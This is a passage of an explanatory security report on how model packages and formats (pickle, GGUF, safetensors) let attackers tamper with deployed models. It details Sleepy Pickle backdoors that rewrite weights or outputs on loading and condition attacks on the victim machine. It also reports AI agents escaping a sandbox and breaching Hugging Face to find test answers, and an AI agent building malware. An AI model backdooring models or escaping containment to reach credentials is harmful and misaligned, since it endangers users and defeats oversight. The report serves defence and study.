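# Model file formats as a channel for tampering with deployed AI systems

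## What a model package contains and what loading it does

A trained AI model reaches its users as a set of files called a model package. Most of the bytes are weights, the numbers learned in training that largely determine how the model behaves. Smaller files specify how software should assemble the model, turn text into numbers and choose the words of a reply. Developers of open-weight models publish the whole package for anyone to download, usually on a model hub, a site for sharing models. The largest hub, run by the company Hugging Face, has over two million models by the company's count.

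Someone who wants to tamper with a deployed model can start with the files in its package. Some formats allow a file to run commands on the computer that opens it. Others hold only data, but that data determines how the model behaves, so someone who edits it can produce a model that loads normally but answers differently. Several people handle the files between the developer's training run and the machine that runs the model for users. Following one model along that route makes it easier to see what each of them could change.

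### Saving and uploading

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for example, is a small chat model from Meta. At the end of training it exists as tensors (arrays of numbers) in the memory of the training machines, and the developer has to write them to disk. Turning a program's objects into bytes is called serialization, and rebuilding the objects from the bytes is called deserialization. Hugging Face's Python library Transformers does both. This model's weights fit in one file. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the library splits the weights of models larger than 50 GB over several files and adds an index of which tensor is in which file.

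PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct Files* lists the contents of one copy of the package. In the table, a token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that has its own number in the model's vocabulary.

| File | Size | Effect on the running model |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 2.3 GB | Holds all the weights |
| config.json | 871 bytes | Sets the architecture: number of layers, vocabulary size and so on |
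| generation_config.json | 189 bytes | Sets how random the replies are and which tokens end them |
| tokenizer.json | 8.7 MB | Maps pieces of text to token numbers |
| tokenizer.model | 2.1 MB | Holds the vocabulary again, for other software |
| tokenizer_config.json | 53.2 KB | Sets the special tokens and the maximum input length; often holds the chat template, which newer packages keep in a separate file |
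| special_tokens_map.json | 296 bytes | Names the tokens with a special role, such as the one that begins a text |
| configuration.json | 2 bytes | Practically none: two bytes is room for an empty pair of braces |
| README.md, LICENSE.txt, USE_POLICY.md | 48.4 KB in all | None; these are for people to read |

A file's size is a poor guide to how much it affects the model's behavior. Editing the tokenizer would change the numbers the model receives for the same words, and changing a few bytes in generation_config.json could cut its replies short.

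A package may also contain Python files. According to *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (jifengwu2k, 2026), config.json does not fully define the model's computation, and tensor names are only conventions until code interprets them. That code normally comes with the user's copy of Transformers, but for an unusual architecture it can come from the repository, and therefore from whoever uploaded it.

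The developer now pushes the folder to the hub. According to Hugging Face's *Sharing*, repositories there use Git, a version-control system for source code, so each upload becomes a commit with its own identifier and the history stays visible. A user who doesn't specify a version gets whatever the uploader last put on the main branch. Hugging Face advises users to specify an exact commit when a model includes its own code, since the code may have changed. The same reasoning applies to weights and templates, though the advice doesn't mention them.

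### Conversion, loading and answering

To run the model on a laptop, many people skip Meta's own files and download a copy that a third party has converted to GGUF, a single-file format for running models locally. The format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, defines the file as containing everything needed to load the model: the weights, the architecture settings, the vocabulary and usually the chat template. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* reports that a recent addition also covers the settings for choosing each next token.

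The same third party usually quantizes the weights, which means storing them with fewer bits. At 16 bits each, 2.3 GB holds about 1.2 billion weights, which would take roughly 0.6 GB at 4 bits. Quantization makes the copy useful but also hard to check. Under the ggml specification, the stored numbers should be close or identical to the originals, and quantization is an accepted reason for a difference. A byte-for-byte comparison with the developer's files therefore can't distinguish a faithfully quantized copy from one that was also tampered with, because both differ from the originals. GGUF has fields for the original source and the name of the person who quantized the model, but these are plain text filled in by whoever writes the file.

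Loading the original package with Hugging Face's Transformers library takes one line of code. The library reads config.json, picks the matching model class and builds that architecture with random weights. It then replaces those with the trained weights from disk. If the package contains the weights both as safetensors and as pickle (Python's built-in format, whose files are instructions for rebuilding objects), the library loads the safetensors copy. Python files from the repository run only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option. It is off by default, and the *Transformers documentation* reserves it for repositories that the user trusts and whose code the user has read.

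Once loaded, a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, so software must first turn the conversation into one. A small program called the chat template joins the messages into one text and adds markers for who is speaking. The tokenizer converts the text to numbers, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, repeating this until a stop token comes up. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that a model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers, so even an honest mistake in the template affects the replies. The template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long by NobodyWho's count, and the application runs it every time a new message arrives.

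### Which formats can run code

How dangerous a format is depends on how much its files can make the loading software do, a rule from *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) that sorts the common formats fairly well. Loading a safetensors file does almost nothing beyond filling arrays with numbers, while loading a pickle file can run nearly any Python function. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how five widely used frameworks save their models, and much of the table follows that survey. In the table, a computation graph is the stored list of operations that turns a model's input into its output.

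| Format | What it stores | Can opening or running it execute code? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch files based on pickle (.bin, .pt, .pth, .ckpt) | Weights or whole Python objects, as instructions for rebuilding them | Yes, on opening, if restrictions are off. The weights-only mode, the default since PyTorch 2.6, allows a small approved set of functions |
| Keras (.keras, older .h5) | Architecture, weights and training settings; "Lambda" layers can carry Python code | Yes, by design, with safe mode off. Digregorio and colleagues also managed it with safe mode on, through flaws that Keras has since fixed |
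| TensorFlow SavedModel | Computation graph, weights and extra files | Yes: the graph's operations can reach files and the network |
| ONNX | Computation graph built from predefined operators, and weights, sometimes in separate files | Not by design, though external libraries can add operators of their own |
| GGUF | Weights, settings, vocabulary and usually a chat template; no computation graph | Not by design, apart from the chat template, which runs in a template interpreter |
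| safetensors | Named tensors and a short text header | No |

Sources disagree about how secure SavedModel is. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) describes it as inherently more secure than pickle because it does not directly run arbitrary Python. TensorFlow's own security policy warns that anyone loading an untrusted SavedModel should assume that the process effectively executes arbitrary code. Both statements can be true, since a graph whose operations can write to disk can do damage without Python. The policy is the safer guide for deciding whether to open a stranger's file. As of 2025, though, Kellas and colleagues knew of no real-world attack through either SavedModel or ONNX.

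ONNX is a format for moving models between frameworks. The project's security document, ONNX (2026), sets a goal of memory-safe reading of untrusted files, which means that a malformed file should not be able to corrupt the program's memory. The document does not extend this goal to running an untrusted model in the project's reference implementation. An ONNX model can also keep its weights in separate files and refer to them by path, so an attacker may try to use a path in the model to make the loader read some other file on the user's disk. ONNX's *External Data Security* describes the checks against this.

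A format that stores only weights avoids most of these problems, but Digregorio and colleagues object that it only shifts the need for trust to the code that defines the architecture. If that code comes from the same unknown source as the weights, the user is little safer. The objection is weaker for a standard architecture, because its code ships with a library that millions of people already run.

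Safer formats have not displaced pickle. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. About a fifth offered no other model format. Uploaders who add a safetensors version often keep the old pickle file so that older software still works.

### Harm to the machine and changes in the model

A model file that runs an attacker's commands harms the computer that loads it. This is called arbitrary code execution, and it can give the attacker stolen passwords or a remote connection while the model itself works normally. Digregorio and colleagues study only such attacks, which target the host system and leave the model's function unchanged.

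Tampering can also change a model's behavior without running any unexpected program on the computer. An attacker who alters the weights, the template or the settings can make the model give worse, biased or dangerous answers, and an antivirus scan has no malicious program to find. Code that runs while a model loads can rewrite the model too, so an attacker who controls the machine controls the answers. Altering the answers does not normally give an attacker control of the machine, unless the model is an agent with permission to run commands there.

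The kind of content that carries the change also matters. Pickle instructions, Python files and the code inside Keras layers are executable, so a scanner can look for them, and a format can exclude them altogether, as safetensors does. Weights, vocabularies and stop tokens are plain data that no format can exclude. A loader cannot distinguish good values from bad ones, because a safetensors file with altered weights is as valid as the original. A format check establishes only that the file is well formed, and detecting an edit requires something to compare the file with. The chat template has features of both kinds of content. It is a program, but it is also ordinary text that anyone with the file can edit, and its output determines what the model reads.

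### Who could tamper

The simplest attacker is an uploader who publishes a malicious model under their own account, perhaps with a name one letter away from a famous one. The uploader controls every file in the package but has to persuade people to download it. Digregorio and colleagues add that an attacker can send the file privately, by email or cloud storage, instead of using a hub.

A redistributor (someone who converts, quantizes or mirrors other people's models) is well placed to tamper with a package, because users already trust the original model and expect the redistributor's files to differ from the developer's. An intruder at the hub has a greater advantage, because they can change the package under the developer's own name. They don't necessarily have to break into the hub's servers. Developers upload with an access token, which Hugging Face's tools store on the developer's computer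 by default, and a thief who copies a token that permits uploads could publish as the developer. Even if the repository is untouched, an attacker could alter the package while a user downloads it over an insecure connection. NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* lists insecure downloads as a risk for one of the company's own tools.

An insider at the developer can alter the weights before publication. Later checks can hardly detect this, because the altered weights are the official ones and match the official release in every comparison. Someone with access to the serving machine can swap the files after the user has checked them, or change the weights in memory. This person need not be an employee. TensorFlow warns that on a server running models for several customers, any customer who supplies a model can execute code in the context of the shared service, and the operator has to provide the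 isolation.

### Backdoors

Most people who tamper with a model would want the change to go unnoticed, so they usually use a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen condition, the trigger, is met. The trigger might be a certain phrase in the user's message. Without it, the model answers as it did before, so its benchmark scores and everyday behavior stay about the same. Ordinary testing samples some inputs and judges the replies, which works well for faults that occur at random, because more tests find more of them. It works less well for a backdoor, because the attacker picks the trigger and can make it very rare. If a trigger phrase would occur by chance in one prompt out of a billion, a tester who tries a million independent prompts still has a 99.9% chance of never meeting it, and the attacker can pick a rarer phrase than that. Testing can also miss a backdoor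 because the tester examined the developer's original while the user is running someone else's converted copy.

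## How pickle files run code and can change a model as it loads

Of the common model formats, pickle gives a file's author the most control over the computer that opens it. Attackers have mostly used that control to install ordinary malware. In June 2024, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits used it to change a language model's answers without changing its stored weights (*Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*). Both uses depend on how pickle turns a file back into objects.

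### The pickle machine

Python programs keep data in objects such as lists, dictionaries and tensors, which can be nested to any depth. Pickle saves such a structure to a file as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. A comment in Python's source code describes the file as a program for a "pickle machine", a small interpreter that comes with Python. The machine carries out each instruction once, in order, until it reaches STOP.

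While it runs, the machine keeps objects in a stack and a memo. Instructions add objects to the top of the stack and remove them from the top. The memo is a numbered list of objects that will be used more than once. If a saved list contains the same object twice, the memo lets the machine rebuild the list with one shared object instead of two copies. At STOP, the machine takes the top object off the stack and returns it to the program that opened the file.

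Most instructions make something simple, such as a number or a piece of text, or gather the top few items on the stack into a tuple, which is a list of fixed length. Python's developers couldn't write an instruction for every class that somebody might invent later, so pickle handles those with a few general ones:

- GLOBAL comes with two names, one for a module (a file of Python code) and one for a function or class inside it. The machine imports the module, finds the item and puts it on the stack. A function or class that the machine can run in this way is a callable.
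- REDUCE takes a callable and a tuple of arguments off the stack, runs the callable with those arguments, and puts the object it returns back on the stack.
- BUILD fills in the details of an object that is already on the stack.

A pickle file contains the name of a callable, such as a function or class, but not its code. Python's *pickle* documentation explains that storing classes this way lets developers fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved with an earlier version. Loading a pickle file therefore normally runs code that is already on the user's computer, but the file determines which code runs and with what arguments.

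### One tensor, step by step

A PyTorch model file is really a ZIP archive. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), the archive holds the raw numbers in separate files and a pickle program, data.pkl, for assembling them into tensors. *03 LOADING TORCH MODEL DETAILS* follows a reader through such an archive for one of Meta's Llama models, instruction by instruction. The first tensor is a table that gives each of the model's 128,256 tokens a row of 4,096 numbers. In slightly shortened form, the machine rebuilds it like this:

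1. It puts an empty dictionary on the stack. This will end up holding the whole model.
2. It puts the tensor's name, "tok_embeddings.weight", on the stack as text.
3. A GLOBAL instruction names a PyTorch function, _rebuild_tensor_v2. The machine imports this function and puts it on the stack.
4. The next instructions prepare the function's arguments. One is a reference to the raw numbers: there are 525,336,576 of them, in the archive's file 0. Others give the position of the first number and the tensor's shape, 128,256 by 4,096.
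5. A REDUCE instruction runs the function with those arguments. It returns a finished tensor, which takes the function's place on the stack.

The machine does the same for the other tensors, stores them all in the dictionary under their names, and stops. The program that opened the file gets a dictionary of 291 tensors.

One of the arguments in step 4 is an empty dictionary of a special type, which the machine has to make with a separate GLOBAL and REDUCE. An ordinary model file therefore causes hundreds of function calls as it loads, so a function call is not in itself a sign that a pickle file is malicious.

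### Why the machine can run anything

Steps 3 to 5 also work for functions unrelated to tensors, because by default the machine imports any function or class that the file names. Python includes functions that run operating-system commands and others that run text as Python code. If a file names one of these and supplies the command or code as an argument, the machine calls the function just as it called the tensor function. The damage happens during loading, so the user can't prevent it by inspecting the result before using it. The attacker can also leave the original instructions in the file, so that the model still loads and works as expected.

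The pickle machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment*, a 2021 article on pickle in machine learning, explains that these limits give no protection because the callable runs outside the machine, in ordinary Python, which has all three. Even GLOBAL alone carries some risk, because importing a Python module runs code in that module.

Removing the two instructions would make pickle safe in this respect but nearly useless for its purpose. It could still store numbers, text and lists, but not a PyTorch tensor or an object of a class from someone's own project. *Sour Pickles*, Slaviero's paper for the 2011 Black Hat security conference, attributes the format's power to its ability to create and fill an object of any class the program can access, without knowing anything about that class.

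One compromise is to let a file name only certain callables. The pickle reader in the Llama walkthrough, for example, is written in Go and can't import Python modules. When it reads the name of PyTorch's tensor function, it looks up a Go function that does the same job. How much a pickle file can do depends on how the loading program responds to the names in it. The standard Python loader accepts all names, while PyTorch's restricted loading mode accepts only a short list.

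### Warnings since 2001

Python's developers were discussing the problem at least fifteen years before PyTorch existed. In October 2001 Tim Peters, one of the language's main developers, passed on a complaint from the programmer Paul Rubin that the documentation was unclear about security. Peters pointed out in *Security review of pickle/marshal docs* (2001) that the documentation was actually reassuring, since it said that pickle's refusal to store code objects at least avoided "the possibility of smuggling Trojan horses into a program". Rubin replied that unpickling can do harm before it returns anything. Python's own cookie module could unpickle the cookies that a browser sent, so a visitor to a website could take over its server.

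The developers disagreed about whether this was a bug. Rubin thought it was, because people would naturally want to load data from strangers and the documentation had made it sound safe. Jeremy Hylton answered that secure loading had never been a design requirement for pickle, so Rubin was asking for a new feature. Hylton's view prevailed at first. Python's bug tracker records that Barry Warsaw rewrote the documentation in November 2001 and left changes to the code for a later version.

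Python's *3.14.6 Security* advised programmers never to unpickle a string of dubious origin. It also described an existing safety check, under which Python would call a function during unpickling only if someone had marked it as safe. In 2003 the developers replaced that check with a warning. Python's creator, Guido van Rossum (2003), called unpickling untrusted data "insane" in a message to the developers' mailing list, *new features for 2.3?*, and added that he "didn't write pickling with safety in mind". In the formal proposal that followed that month, *PEP 307*, van Rossum and Peters (2003) argued that the check gave "a false sense of security", because nobody had audited the code and known bugs made the check easy to get around. They thought people were better off knowing that a format was insecure than relying on an unproven protection.

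That was a reasonable decision for a general-purpose language in 2003, but it left every later user of pickle with only a warning as default protection. Almost twenty years later, PyTorch added a restricted loader that again required functions to be approved in advance.

In 2021 Trail of Bits raised the issue with the maintainers of PyTorch and its model-sharing site, PyTorch Hub. They replied within two days that they would consider adding warnings, but that they did not carefully audit the code of submitted models and considered users responsible for checking that a model was trustworthy. Trail of Bits found this inadequate because attackers were already publishing software packages under names that resembled popular ones. It had recommended a safer format, which the maintainers did not appear to be adopting.

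### Why machine learning used it anyway

Pickle is convenient because it comes with Python and works on almost any object. It also lets researchers stop a long training run and resume it later. PyTorch's save function uses pickle by default, so many people have made pickle files without choosing the format.

The warnings were also easy to disregard because they concerned files from strangers. Pickle is fine for researchers who reload files from their own training runs. The risk grew when people began publishing such files for others to load, and by then libraries had been built around the format and people were used to it.

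Pickle is still widely used. Kellas and colleagues surveyed popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025 and found that those containing pickle models had over 2.1 billion downloads a month. This figure overstates how often people load pickle, because many of these repositories also offer safetensors and software often loads that safer copy instead. Repositories that offered only pickle still had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

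### Reading a pickle file without running it

Because opening a pickle file can run code, an analyst needs a way to examine the file without running its contents. Trail of Bits released a free tool for this, Fickling, with its 2021 article. Fickling has its own version of the pickle machine, which works through the same instructions but records each function call instead of making it. It outputs a readable Python program equivalent to what the file would do. For a pickled list of three items, that program is a single line. If someone has added code to the file, an extra call appears beside it.

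Kellas and colleagues ran Fickling on pickle models from 1,500 popular repositories to list every callable the models reference. They got results for all but 74, where the download or the trace failed.

Even when analysts know which function a file will call, they still have to judge whether the call is harmful. Fickling can make that judgment automatically, but a clean result doesn't prove that a file is safe. The 2021 version printed a warning that a file might be unsafe even when it passed, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23875 · Pypi · Fickling* (2026) reproduces a report of dangerous files that the tool's checks rated as likely safe. The developers have kept extending the tool. Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) describes added analysis for machine-learning files, and PyPI's *Fickling*, the tool's page on the public index of Python packages,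 lists a release from November 2026.

Fickling can write pickle files as well as read them, which is useful for making test cases. Trail of Bits used it to build Sleepy Pickle.

### Sleepy Pickle

An attacker who hides code in a model file doesn't know what else will be on the computer that loads it. A well-run company may load its models in an isolated environment with few privileges and a firewall that blocks outgoing connections, where a program meant to steal files achieves little. Trail of Bits reasoned that the code can always reach one valuable thing, the model itself. The model's answers also have to reach its users, so no firewall will block them.

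In a Sleepy Pickle attack, the attacker adds a function to a pickle file that contains a normal model. When the victim loads the file, the pickle machine rebuilds the model, and the added function changes it in memory before anyone uses it. The function can overwrite some of the weights, which alters what the model has learned. It can also replace one of the model object's methods, the pieces of code that a program calls to use the model. Python lets a running program replace methods on almost any object. The replacement can read everything users send and rewrite everything the model sends back, without changing the weights.

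Trail of Bits built three demonstrations. The first used GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers used a modified version of ROME, a published method for changing a single fact in a model, to prepare a small edit to the weights. The edit made the model falsely claim that drinking bleach cures the flu, and was meant to leave the rest of its knowledge intact. They then added code to the normal model file that would apply the edit on loading. The edit changes so few weights that the addition can make the file less than 0.1% larger. That is under 6 MB for GPT-2-XL, which takes up about 6 GB at 32 bits per weight.

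In the second demonstration, the added code stole data from a language model application of the kind companies use to summarize meetings and documents. It replaced the method that produces the model's output with one that also saved what users submitted. When someone submitted a document containing a secret word, the model's reply included everything saved so far, so the attacker could collect the data as an ordinary customer of the application. Tools that monitor a company's network for leaks would have little to detect, since the data leaves in a normal reply.

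The third attack targeted people who read web-page summaries. The added code again replaced the output method, this time to insert malicious links into the summaries. People tend to trust links that an assistant gives them, and Trail of Bits notes that a more careful attacker could tailor each link to the page being summarized.

These demonstrations are proofs of concept, and the file overhead is the only measurement reported. Trail of Bits published example outputs, but no success rates and no test of how well GPT-2-XL kept its other knowledge. This hardly matters for the second and third demonstrations, because replacing a method is ordinary programming and would work on a model of any size. The first demonstration is weaker evidence about current models. The loading step would be the same, but whether a small edit to the weights can plant a false fact without damaging other knowledge depends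 on the model and the editing method.

### Why comparing files can miss the change

The attack leaves the stored weights unchanged, so extracting them and comparing them with the developer's would reveal no difference. Trail of Bits claims that a static comparison cannot detect the change to the model and that the attack leaves no trace on the disk, but both claims hold only for the weights. The file also contains the added instructions, which make it slightly longer than the developer's version and change its digest (a short fingerprint computed from the whole file). A user with a trustworthy digest of the genuine file would catch this, but a user relying on a digest from the attacker's own repository would not, because that digest would describe the attacker's file.

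Checking the model file isn't always enough, because the code can sit in another pickle file that the same program loads, such as a data file, and change the model from there. The model file itself is then unaltered, so its digest still matches. An organization that relies on digests would need to check every pickle file its program opens.

Another option is to compare the weights in memory after loading with the ones on disk. This would expose the GPT-2-XL edit but not the other two demonstrations, which leave the weights in memory unchanged.

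An attacker can also target specific victims. The pickle machine has no conditional instructions, but the Python code it calls can test any condition, and in the GPT-2-XL demonstration it used the computer's time zone to determine whether to edit the model. Trail of Bits had raised this possibility in 2021, and listed the time of day and the computer's name, language settings and network address as other things such code could check.

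Tampering that occurs only when a condition is met during loading is harder to find by testing than a backdoor with a trigger phrase. Someone testing for the backdoor has the altered model and could, with great luck, type the phrase. But a tester whose computer doesn't meet the loading condition has the unaltered model, so no prompt will reveal the tampering. Repeating the tests on the machine that will serve users helps if the condition concerns the machine, but not if it concerns the date.

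Trail of Bits followed up with a variant called Sticky Pickle, designed to copy itself into the new file whenever someone saves the model again, so that a fine-tuned version would carry it to more users. The variant also disguises its code to make it harder for scanners to recognize.

### Compared with uploading an altered model

An attacker could instead publish a model that already misbehaves, but Trail of Bits argues that Sleepy Pickle has two advantages over this approach. The first is stealth. According to Trail of Bits, an attacker who spreads a malicious model through a hub has to publish the code that runs it, where anyone can read what it does, while Sleepy Pickle adds the malicious part only when the model loads. David Brauchler, a consultant at the security firm NCC Group, told Dark Reading (*'Sleepy Pickle' Exploit Subtly Poisons ML Models*) that this could let an attack go unnoticed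 for much longer.

That is a fair comparison with models that contain malicious code, but it is much less convincing for models with malicious weights, because a safetensors file with altered weights contains no code for a scanner to find. Sleepy Pickle needs executable code in the file. It also needs a victim who loads pickle files without restrictions, which PyTorch did by default in June 2024 but no longer does.

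The second advantage is reach, and the case for it is stronger. An altered model does nothing until someone chooses to download it. With Sleepy Pickle, the victim can keep using a model they already trust, and the attacker only has to get one pickle file of any kind into the program that loads that model. Altered weights are also the same for everyone who downloads them, so someone other than the target may discover the tampering. Code in a pickle file can check where it is running and change the model only for the target. The technique looks most useful against one well-defended organization, while uploading altered weights seems simpler for reaching the general public.

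Hidden code in a pickle file can both replace a model's methods and edit its weights. Brauchler suggested that organizations that must use a pickle model could load it in an isolated environment and save it again as safetensors. Isolation protects their other computers, and the conversion removes replaced methods, which safetensors can't store. But if the hidden code edits the weights during the conversion, the new file stores the edited weights as ordinary data, and the model remains altered. Brauchler called the conversion a "Band-Aid" because the absence of malicious code in a file doesn't show that the people who made the model are trustworthy.

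### Real use

No one is known to have used Sleepy Pickle against a real target. Documented attacks with pickle files target the computer rather than the model. HiddenLayer's *pickle strike* (2022) examined three malicious files, taken from public repositories, that installed Cobalt Strike, Metasploit and Mythic, all toolkits for controlling other people's machines. Rapid7 later described pickle files in open-source models that led to another such tool, VShell.

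In the nearest thing to a field test, Trail of Bits researchers uploaded a pickle file to a test repository on Hugging Face (*Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, 2025). The file could fetch a different model from the internet and load it in place of the original, and the site's scanners did not flag it. This swaps the whole model instead of editing it, but the user still ends up with a model other than the one they believe they downloaded.

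The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring. Criminals can make money immediately from controlling a computer, but usually not from making a model give subtly wrong answers, so most have little reason to try the latter. An attacker with a specific target might have a reason, and outside researchers are unlikely to find an attack that stays inactive on every other machine. Some attackers have already started to manipulate what models tell their users by a different route. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a campaign that did this through the chat templates of GGUF files.

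## Malicious models found on public hubs

Most malicious models that researchers have found on public hubs attack the computer that loads them. Published reports usually describe a single campaign, so they are better evidence of what attackers do than of how often they do it. The exception is a 2024 study that searched most of Hugging Face.

### A search of the hub in 2024

In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe running a detection system called MalHug for over three months on a mirror of Hugging Face that the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group keeps on its own servers. The scan covered 705,991 model repositories, about 133,000 of them empty, and 176,386 datasets, for a total of 179.4 terabytes. It excluded models with restricted access.

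MalHug first narrows the set of files to examine. It disassembles pickle files without running them and looks for functions that could do harm, such as those that run text as code or start another program. In Keras files, it looks for Lambda layers, which can carry Python code. It also checks the loading scripts that come with some datasets, which are Python files that Hugging Face's software ran by default at the time.

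MalHug then traces how data moves through the suspicious code, a technique called taint analysis. Code that reads a computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords, and passes them to a network connection is probably stealing them. MalHug also compares the code with known malicious patterns. Experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand.

Most of the first step's hits were harmless. The Python function getattr, which fetches part of an object by name, accounted for 3,775 of the hits in model files, and the researchers found no malicious use of it. They identified 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,800 model repositories (one in 6,300 excluding empty ones). Of these models, 76 used pickle or one of its variants and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. The researchers also found nine malicious dataset scripts.

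The malicious code mostly gave an attacker remote control or stole information. One account had published ten models that opened a reverse shell, which makes the victim's computer connect to the attacker's and take commands from it. A dataset script stole passwords and cookies from Chrome.

The malicious files' upload dates ranged from March 2022 to June 2024, with the largest share in the first half of 2024. Zhao and colleagues see a rising trend. It may be real, but the hub was also growing quickly, and Hugging Face had probably removed some of the older malicious files before the team looked.

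The total of 91 could be too high, because it includes some proofs of concept by researchers, which Zhao and colleagues say pose no direct harm. Their list of dangerous functions may also be incomplete, so they could have missed some malicious models. More fundamentally, MalHug searches only for code. The team classed safetensors and GGUF as secure, so a model with altered weights or an altered chat template would not have counted.

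### Pickle files that hand over the computer

In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two more models with reverse shells, which Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed the scanner.

These two models were probably an experiment. ReversingLabs noted that they did not imitate a popular model and looked more like a test of a new method. They came in an archive format that PyTorch's standard loading function can't open, so the attack would have failed on anyone who loaded them in the usual way. One of the repositories was called "ballr7", and Zhao and colleagues had already suggested a link between a repository called "baller10" and an earlier account called "baller423", which had both offered models with reverse shells. One person may have been behind all three, though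 the similar names are weak evidence.

The files Rapid7 found look more like the work of criminals. One Hugging Face account had uploaded four PyTorch files. At least two were 495 bytes long, far too small to hold a useful language model. Loading them made the computer download a remote access trojan, a program that lets someone else operate the machine. In one case the trojan was in the same Hugging Face repository. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files. Rapid7 says a suspected Chinese state group has used the same toolkit, VShell, but it does not attribute these files to anyone and gives no number of downloads or victims.

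Similar files were still getting past the scanners in March 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a 10.2 KB pickle file that posed as Alibaba's language model Qwen2. The file had been downloaded 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it.

### Fake models in autumn 2026

By then PyTorch no longer ran arbitrary pickle code by default. This may be why the two campaigns reported that autumn relied mainly on Python files in the repository and on users who had turned on trust_remote_code.

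The larger campaign began in September 2026. The firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, most disguised as small test versions of Qwen2. The campaign targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors, which are also good for mining cryptocurrency. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), published on the Russian news site SecurityLab, summarizes the findings.

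The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. The program also removed other people's miners from the machine, and some versions opened a reverse shell. Pluto's researchers discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the accounts involved, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face's automated checks had missed the repository with the miner script because they scanned for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not detect what the Python code was doing.

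The other campaign lasted less than a day. On 24 November a new account published a fake Llama model containing a program designed to steal passwords and access keys and send them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had created it and published the attacker's own secrets. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a summary of research by the software company JFrog, the leak included an API key, a database password and a list of tasks.

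JFrog concluded from this with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was ARTEX, a system for offensive security work, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it. Five hours later the account published a second fake without weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day. Two were fake models, nine tested how software loads a tokenizer, and two were empty repositories for collecting stolen data.

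### The break-in at Hugging Face

All these uploaders seem to have used their own accounts, so a user who downloaded only from well-known developers would have avoided their models. That precaution does not help if someone breaks into the hub itself, as AI agents did in July 2026.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test used ExploitGym, a set of exercises in attacking software, and the company had reduced the usual safeguards. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents escaped from their isolated environment and went looking for the exercises' answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might store.

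The agents got in on 11 July, when one of them uploaded a dataset in HDF5, a format for numerical data that older Keras models also use. An HDF5 file can point to a second file that holds its numbers, and this one pointed to a file on the Hugging Face server that processed the upload. The server read that file and returned its contents, which included some of the server's credentials. Later that day the agents exploited a template in a dataset's settings to run commands on the server.

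According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers, took full control of at least one machine and gained administrator-level access to a cluster. They also obtained credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents accessed little customer data. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 of their actions between 9 and 13 July. According to passages from it quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the customer content they accessed consisted of five datasets, all apparently connected with the exercises.

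The agents almost certainly could have altered some stored models. One agent had found access tokens for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and had confirmed that the accounts could upload files. Anyone with those tokens could have replaced files in the repositories those users were allowed to edit. However, any replacement would have appeared in the repository's history as a new commit.

Write access to the storage system behind the repositories would have been more serious. The agents used a stolen signing key to forge a token for this system and used it to download a private 731 MB file. OpenAI describes it as a read token. The same key might also have produced a write token, depending on how the storage system checks permissions. The agents also changed one of Hugging Face's private source code repositories, but the change never reached the main version or the live site.

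Hugging Face has found no sign that the agents altered a public model. Its first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site), and said the company had verified that its own software packages were clean. The later timeline was firmer about models and listed none among the affected content. Outsiders have little means of confirming this. The security company HiddenLayer, for instance, published its own analysis but worked only from publicly accessible material, including files that the agents had left behind.

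The agents wanted test answers, so they had no obvious reason to change a model. They did try swapping a file when it suited their purpose. On OpenAI's own network, they made a software image and got a package server to store it under a trusted image's name, so other machines requesting the trusted image could have received theirs instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. Hugging Face's models were probably not altered, but the agents' lack of interest in them explains this at least as well as the site's defenses do.

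### What the attackers wanted

The table puts the cases in order of time, with the poisoned GGUF models of November 2026 for comparison.

| Case | What the attacker did | Apparent aim | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, uploads of 2022–2024 | Put code in 91 models and 9 dataset scripts | Mostly remote control and theft of information; some research tests | No count of victims |
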